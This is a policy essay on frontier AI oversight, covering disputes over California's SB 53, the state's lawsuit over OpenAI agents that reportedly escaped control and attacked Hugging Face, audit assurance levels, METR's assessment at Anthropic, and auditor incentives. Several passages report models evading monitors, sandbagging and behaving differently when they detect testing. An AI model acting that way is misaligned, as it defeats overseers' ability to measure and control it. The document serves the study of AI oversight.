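The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, over GPT-5.3-Codex, and again in September. Between the two accusations, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in the four categories named in the EU Code. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports for the next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that framework, but according to the Midas Project the framework does not cover loss of control.

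This dispute is simpler than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether a report contains a tier. OpenAI also had little to lose by publishing the missing tiers, so commercial pressure probably doesn't explain the omission. Perhaps the staff who wrote the launch reports were still working from the older framework. A legal duty can help prevent even that sort of carelessness, if someone enforces it.

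California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, the day of the White House accord (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*, 2026).

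The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control while missing or ignoring signs that they had escaped, and that the company broke its own internal policies. These claims are untested in court, but they suggest that a public promise can carry legal risk even without a special AI law.

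The case also shows how hard it is to investigate a company from outside. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not give details of all the incidents it knew of. The state said it instead received "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in 2025 that SB 53 contained no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. In this case Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI, but if a company skipped an evaluation, there would be no victim to notice.

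### Writing a thinner framework for the law

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, shortly before the law took effect, published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher objects that this document sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the detailed commitments remain in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is not enforceable under SB 53. This appears to be legal, because SB 53 requires a company to submit a framework but not its most demanding one. On Gallagher's account, the attorney general could not have enforced the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

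Gallagher gives no reply from Anthropic to this criticism. When the company published the compliance document, it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary view of best practice, which could go beyond legal requirements. Keeping the voluntary policy separate from legal duties has some merit, because a company that is penalized for every broken promise has a reason to promise less. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing a round of evaluations three days late. If its whole policy had been legally binding, that delay might have exposed it to a fine, and its lawyers would probably have advised it to stop publishing such tight deadlines.

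OpenAI has also divided its commitments between two documents, and describes the Frontier Governance Framework as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". This legal document covers loss of control, so it isn't thinner in every respect. But both companies can choose which of their promises California may enforce, and can change those promises. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model under the new wording and explain the change weeks later.

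### How much a $1 million fine deters

SB 53's maximum fine equalled about 26 minutes of Anthropic's sales in early 2026, and the company has grown quickly since. Because the maximum is a fixed sum, it matters less as a company grows.

| Annual revenue | Time needed to take in $1 million |
|---|---|
| $500 million (where the heavier duties begin) | 17.5 hours |
| $20 billion | 26 minutes |
| $50 billion | 10.5 minutes |
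| $100 billion | 5.3 minutes |

A company could face more than one fine, and the law does not define what counts as a single violation. If a court treated each of OpenAI's missing tiers as a separate violation, four categories across three releases would make twelve violations, with a maximum penalty of $12 million. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking investment in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, nearly double the figure Gallagher gave in the spring.

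The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or about 11 days of sales, grows with the company, but it may still be too low if breaches are hard to detect. If regulators catch one breach in four, the expected cost of a 3% fine is 0.75% of annual revenue, or $150 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. That would not deter the lab in the earlier example, which stood to gain $200 million by launching six weeks early. If regulators caught four breaches in five, the expected cost would rise to $480 million, more than the lab stood to gain. Raising fines may therefore achieve less than a legislature expects if no one has the means to detect breaches.

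A company that is sued also risks an injunction as well as fines. Bonta is asking for one, and if it restricted how OpenAI tests its models, it could cost the company far more than $12 million. SB 53 itself provides only for civil penalties when a company breaks its framework.

### Possible repairs

Lawmakers could begin by requiring every framework to state a safeguard for each risk tier and every launch report to state the model's tier. This would fill the gap that Gallagher found in Anthropic's document and make any missing tier a clear breach. A company could still attach a weak safeguard to each tier, so someone outside the company needs the authority to judge whether a safeguard is good enough.

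A second change would require a company to give notice before weakening a rule, but let it tighten one immediately. OpenAI disclosed on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, and confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. If it had announced a looser rule on the first date, a 30-day notice period would have prevented it from applying that rule by the second. People would argue about which changes count as weakening. Anthropic, for example, presented the first narrowing of its threshold for AI research as a clarification. The simplest answer is to make a company wait whenever it changes a threshold or safeguard, unless a regulator agrees that the new version is stricter.

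Lawmakers could also bar a company from weakening a safeguard once a model has reached the threshold that triggers it. This would address the most obvious abuse, but a company can see a threshold coming and weaken the safeguard first. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment before any model had crossed the relevant threshold. A company might also delay a test to keep its freedom to amend the rule. A better law would hold the company to the text in force when a model's training begins, because a company cannot easily delay training to avoid a bad result. A company that later discovered a mistake in the text could ask a regulator for an exception and publish its reasons.

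Of these changes, I expect advance notice to be the easiest to pass into law, because companies would still decide what their commitments say and would lose only the ability to change them at the last minute.

### Trust but verify, or set the standard

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047. According to Lawfare, that bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have imposed liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom thought it was too broad and poorly suited to the pace of the technology. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

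Singer and colleagues defend this approach in their Carnegie report. They would let companies manage their own risks, subject to public checks, because the companies hold much of the technical expertise. Legislators could then use the evidence to write better rules. The report presents SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. As the report discloses, two of its writers have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, one to Anthropic and one to the state office that receives the incident reports.

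Critics reply that California is trusting companies now and has postponed most of the verification. SB 53 gives no agency a routine duty to check whether a company's evaluations were sound. Legislators also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general update the law's main definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them. Gallagher thinks that even reliable verification would not make up for an undemanding framework. She agrees with Dean Ball that policymakers probably should not write technical standards themselves. She would give the job to an expert body supervised by the government, as in accounting.

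The Carnegie argument that legislators should not have fixed detailed safeguards in 2025 is persuasive, but its weak point is the supply of evidence. If the law counts few events as incidents, and companies can answer a subpoena with blog posts, legislators may know little more in two years than they do now. The critics' proposed expert body is an answer to the problem of hollow frameworks, but it doesn't exist yet and would need staff, money and some agreement about what a good safeguard looks like. In the meantime, California could widen its definition of an incident and require notice of changes without settling the larger argument.

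Congress may settle the question first. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills under debate by December, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the critics want because it would require models to meet government standards. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law.

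## What an external audit can establish

The White House accord and Illinois law both call for audits, but people use the word "audit" for anything from a few days of testing a public product to years of work inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one in which an independent outsider uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people who would do this work have helped to define it.

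Model evaluations and red-team tests can give an auditor evidence of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but they do not show whether the company released the version it tested or acted on the results. A company writes its own transparency reports, such as those SB 53 requires at each launch. A careful reader may spot a contradiction in one, as critics did with OpenAI and xAI, but cannot tell what the company left out.

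An external auditor checks whether a company's claims are true and judges whether its practices are good enough. Say a lab reports that it spent four weeks testing whether a model helps with dangerous pathogens, and found nothing alarming. To verify this, the auditor reads the logs, checks the dates and reruns some of the tests. The auditor may find that the report is accurate but the testing was poor, perhaps because nobody gave the model a search tool that real users would have. Judging the quality of the testing requires a standard, which could come from the lab's own framework, a law or good practice elsewhere in the industry. Financial auditors also do both when they check a company's figures and assess the internal controls that produced them.

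### Why one model is not enough

A lab runs many models and versions, including research models, previews for business partners and variants with fewer restrictions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. The flagship product may be well protected while an internal tool has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry them out piece by piece when software connects it to other tools. Or a lab may guard its public service but leave the model's weights exposed on a research server, where a thief could take the model without any of the safeguards.

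Models that a company uses only internally need particular attention because they may be its most capable and customers never see them. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release does not adequately manage risk, and the Hugging Face breach later supported that view. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company that built them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR staff also spent three weeks at Anthropic and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, three weeks at OpenAI trying to defeat the systems that monitor internal agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

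Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as AI systems. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that an accurate record of its use can reveal a model the company has not disclosed. Governance covers who may approve a launch, how staff handle incidents, and whether they feel able to object. Examining it also helps an auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, since a safety memo is less reliable if its writer needed to reach a particular conclusion before launch.

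### Access to models, records and people

With black-box access, an auditor can send a model requests and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the internal activity they produce, and can modify the model to see what changes. Gray-box access gives a partial view of the internals. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, and many had no more access than an ordinary user.

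An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be usually needs a version without safeguards. Otherwise the auditor cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or a filter is blocking it, and the difference matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. The auditor may also need training records, incident reports, internal risk assessments and minutes of meetings where executives made decisions.

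Documents are not much use without someone to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, or it cannot audit that role's work.

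Each extra person with access increases the risk of a leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce the risk by having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. They can also use a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where the auditor can test the model without copying it and the company cannot watch the tests. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

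### One claim at four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that a reader can tell a three-week test from a multi-year investigation. Their cost figures are very rough estimates, and their dates are forecasts made in January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor still assumes | When feasible |
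|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | The company's statements are true | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; sample logs; computing records; interviews | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
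| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any relevant person, record or decision | The monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

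If a company claims its new model "cannot materially help an attacker" break into computer networks, the auditor has to establish what the claim means before testing it. "Materially help" might mean enabling a novice to do what would otherwise take an expert. "Cannot" might mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but its safeguards stop attackers from using it.

At AAL-1, a small team tests the model for about three weeks, with the safeguards on and off. If every attack fails, the team can report that it found no evidence of material help, which is much weaker than the company's claim. Even if the team made 300 attempts and they were a fair sample of what attackers would try, the true success rate could be as high as 1% (the 95% upper confidence limit is about three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, an attacker who automated 10,000 attempts could expect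 100 successes. The auditor also relies on the company's word that the model it tested is the one that will be released.

An AAL-2 auditor also checks that the released model matches the tested one by comparing their statistical signatures. The auditor repeats some of the company's experiments, checks whether staff cherry-picked favourable results, and asks the people who ran the tests what went wrong. It also checks for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. These checks make the company's claim better supported, but only for what the auditor sampled. If the company has 50 variants of the model and the auditor examines ten at random, it has an 80% chance of missing a single dangerous variant.

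At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years, can examine every model, and watches major training runs as they happen. Computing records should expose any large undisclosed run. The company can therefore no longer pass by submitting a safe model and hiding a dangerous one. If it changes the released model significantly, the auditor's certificate lapses. A determined company might still tamper with the monitoring.

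AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect data centres at short notice, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level of scrutiny from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

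The levels are better at ruling out deception than ignorance. If nobody has discovered the technique that would turn the model into a capable attacker, an honest company and an AAL-4 auditor will both miss it. More access gives the auditor a better chance of finding the technique, but no level can strictly prove that the model cannot become a capable attacker.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. It acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a company trying to game the review. The obstacles to the higher levels are technical tools that don't yet exist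 and secrets that companies don't want to share. Money is not an obstacle for the leading labs, since the higher levels would cost them only a few hours' revenue a year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Companies had begun to share more of those secrets by autumn 2026. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. The most detailed result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

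METR investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the increase came from AI doing the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen staff and studied data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one.

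METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Its main published measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

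When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But it found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

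Anthropic's internal scores, which include unreleased models, make it hard to argue that the company made one big jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise progressed at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could still make that argument. An outsider could not have settled the question by testing Anthropic's products, however skilfully.

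Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, however. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence and describe it in general terms. The redacted evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of what might slow future research. A sceptic who saw only the published range of 1.1 to 2.9 could still believe that very little had changed. METR had better grounds for its conclusion than it could show, so the public has to trust its judgment. That is still better than trusting Anthropic's, because METR gains less from a reassuring answer.

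METR's access also had limits. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment comes close to AAL-2 in length and depth, but it was meant to answer one question about Anthropic, not to establish whether the company as a whole is safe.

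METR had reviewed a different section of Anthropic's August risk report two weeks earlier, on much thinner evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call that review "relatively lightweight" because they had only the company's internal version of the report. Someone who hears that METR has reviewed a company therefore needs to know what kind of review it was.

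### How METR read the August risk report

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

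The published sentence was probably true, so an auditor who only verified claims might have passed it. But Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration was a factor of two, and the public wording overstated the company's certainty that it was below that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

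The dispute was partly about what to measure. In August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would have gone without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's November figure compares the company's recent progress with its progress since March 2024. When Anthropic introduced the threshold in February, its baseline was the pace from 2018 to 2024. A company could be above two on one of these measures and below it on another. An auditor can point out the mismatch, but someone has to decide which measure counts.

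METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about research automation. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its size and wording, and because people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds up their work. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it. In November METR found a very similar pattern. An auditor who confirmed only that the survey took place and that Anthropic reported the answers correctly would have missed both problems.

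### Findings that go out of date

METR's conclusion about the July models was sixteen weeks old when METR published it. Companies change their systems constantly, and a model update, a connection to a new tool or a relaxed filter can make an accurate finding misleading within days.

Brundage and colleagues want auditing to be continuous, with some parts of a company checked more often than others. An auditor might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each training run, launch or serious incident as it happens, and use software to monitor live systems constantly. The auditor would list the conditions under which each finding holds, such as the model version and the filters in use, and the finding would lapse automatically if any of them changed.

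The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed earlier. An auditor who checked the classifiers shortly before the gap opened could have written a favourable and accurate report that misled readers for most of a year. Automated monitoring might have caught the problem much sooner, but only if it had covered the part that failed. It would also require the company to keep its systems open to the auditor between visits.

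### Tests that no longer measure the model

A test stops being useful once a model solves nearly all of it, because a stronger model cannot score much higher. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached this point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows by roughly 60% during an eleven-week audit. If an auditor designs a test with tasks four times as long as current models can manage, newer models would catch up in about seven months.

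Auditors can write harder tests, but long tasks are expensive to build and to compare with human performance. They can also use other evidence, as METR did at Anthropic when it combined benchmarks with interviews and research data. Such evidence stays useful after a test is saturated, but it depends more on the auditor's judgment. Two competent teams could interpret the same interviews differently, and readers of their reports would struggle to tell which was right.

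A model may also behave differently when tested. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but that such recognition is no longer visible in newer models' reasoning. An auditor reading that reasoning could therefore miss the change in behaviour.

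Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of real use would be enough, because they don't help anyone anticipate problems. An auditor with white-box access could also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, which suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better than it was. The method depends on how well researchers can identify the right activity, but it is a practical reason to give auditors more than chat access.

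### Auditing against an empty standard

Better access does not help much if the auditor is checking against an undemanding standard, which was Gallagher's worry about Anthropic's SB 53 framework. The standard also determines which risks the auditor looks for. Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that audits should cover. By their comparison, neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers these risks, so an auditor who checked only compliance with those laws could ignore them.

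One remedy is to let auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming that a company met its own. METR did something like this when it criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, although no official standard specified how a company should use a staff survey. Expert judgment can therefore partly make up for a weak standard. But there is no agreed standard for what makes an audit rigorous, so a company that dislikes a strict auditor's criteria can argue that they are only one expert's opinion, and it may be able to find another expert who disagrees.

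The same problem could arise under the White House accord, because each signatory will set its own minimum standards. If one company requires its staff to investigate every alarm from its monitoring system within an hour and another allows a month, both could receive a clean report.

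## Who selects, pays and licenses the auditors

In most industries that rely on private audits, the company being audited chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client, and the people endangered by the fault are not the ones paying for the audit. This can distort an audit even without bribery. An auditor can interpret an ambiguous log in the company's favour, test for three days instead of ten, or put the worst finding in an appendix, and each choice will look like ordinary professional judgement.

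### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. A second team repeated a random sample of these auditors' readings (back-checking). In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings matched the second team's.

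Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. They evidently could measure accurately, so the old rules must have given them a reason to misreport.

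The plants with more honest auditors then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a regulator that could shut them down. Without that threat, accurate reports might have changed very little. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it is unclear how much any one of them would achieve alone.

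### What changed after Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron had hidden large debts in outside partnerships, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, collapsed the next year. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* uses the case to show that one fraud can destroy an auditor. But Andersen already had a reputation to protect when it approved Enron's accounts.

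Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board, which the SEC supervises, registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can fine or ban them. Congress also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, so the reform was milder than Gujarat's.

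Inspections seem to improve audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors the board could inspect with those in countries whose governments would not let its inspectors in. The auditors it could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and warned more often that a client might fail.

Even so, in 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits examined. Inspectors often pick riskier audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower. Staff at KPMG, another of the largest firms, also obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which defeated the purpose of surprise inspections. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

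### Few auditors and few clients

These lessons apply only partly to frontier AI. Back-checks would probably catch invented results and careless testing, because a second team can rerun a lab's test or check the dates in a log, just as it can repeat a smoke reading within days. They would be less useful for judgements such as whether a lab's safeguards are sufficient, because two honest auditors could disagree.

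Frontier AI also has very few clients, which weakens the threat of losing a licence. Suppose an audit firm has *n* clients of equal value. If it reports a serious fault, it loses that client with probability *r*. If it hides the fault, it loses its licence with probability *p*, and with it all *n* clients. A firm that cares only about money will report the fault if:

p × n ≥ r, or p ≥ r/n

If *r* is one half, a firm with 100 clients will be honest when it has a 0.5% chance of losing its licence, while a firm with two clients needs a 25% chance. A regulator may also hesitate to ban one of only two or three qualified auditors, which lowers *p*. Random assignment and central payment bring *r* close to zero because a strict auditor no longer loses income. Back-checks raise *p*.

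The formula treats a firm as a single decision-maker, so it implies that Andersen, with more than 2,000 listed clients, should have been very hard to tempt. Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled the account. An AI auditor with a dedicated team at each lab could have the same problem.

### Access on the companies' terms

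Labs choose their own auditors under all of the current voluntary arrangements, including the White House accord.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot make them leave. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced in November, each work within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay.

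A lab with power over an audit's scope can steer the auditor away from the lab's weakest area, and the power to redact can matter just as much. Anthropic used both powers during METR's autumn assessment. Even a short delay could make a finding useless to anyone deciding whether to object to a launch. OpenAI can ask its assessors to wait, which is a weaker power than a veto.

Neither arrangement gives the auditors a secure audit right, meaning that the lab cannot withdraw their access or their right to report whenever it likes. No American law in force in December 2026 requires a lab to admit an outside auditor, so a company could decline to renew an agreement after a harsh report, though it would probably face some embarrassment. METR runs on donations and said in 2025 that it took no payment from labs for its evaluations, so losing a client would hurt it less than it would hurt a commercial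 firm. But a lab can still put pressure on METR by withholding the access it needs to do its work.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it less dependent on either. But two of the leading competitors therefore rely on the same small nonprofit, which could miss the same danger at both if it had a blind spot.

### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so companies cannot easily avoid all three.

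The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's main duties, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

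The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read documents on company premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with "appropriate redactions". The state's emergency agency and attorney general can request the report but are legally entitled only to a redacted copy, so they may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the auditor's most important evidence. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

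Illinois does not license auditors. It requires "demonstrated competence" and work that follows generally accepted auditing standards, but frontier AI has no such standards yet. California, by contrast, passed a law in September 2026 under which the state will approve private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), but no company has to hire one. A state agency must set the criteria for approving IVOs and the procedures for withdrawing approval by 2028, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of the law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition says that it bars anyone unregistered from offering an AI audit.

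California lets an approved auditor accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses that does not depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. This gives a company some reason to hire an approved auditor without letting it buy immunity. The Illinois and California laws would work better together, since Illinois creates demand for audits and California offers a way to judge auditors.

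### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would require audits by licensed auditors. The sponsors first circulated a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, CAISI, with a budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, would have licensed IVOs. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed an IVO. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

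That last provision drew most of the opposition. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. The sponsors shortened the nearly 300-page draft and, joined by two more members from each party, introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", said the new version was by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced.

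The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous three years. Like California's SB 53, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Tier | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
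| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year |
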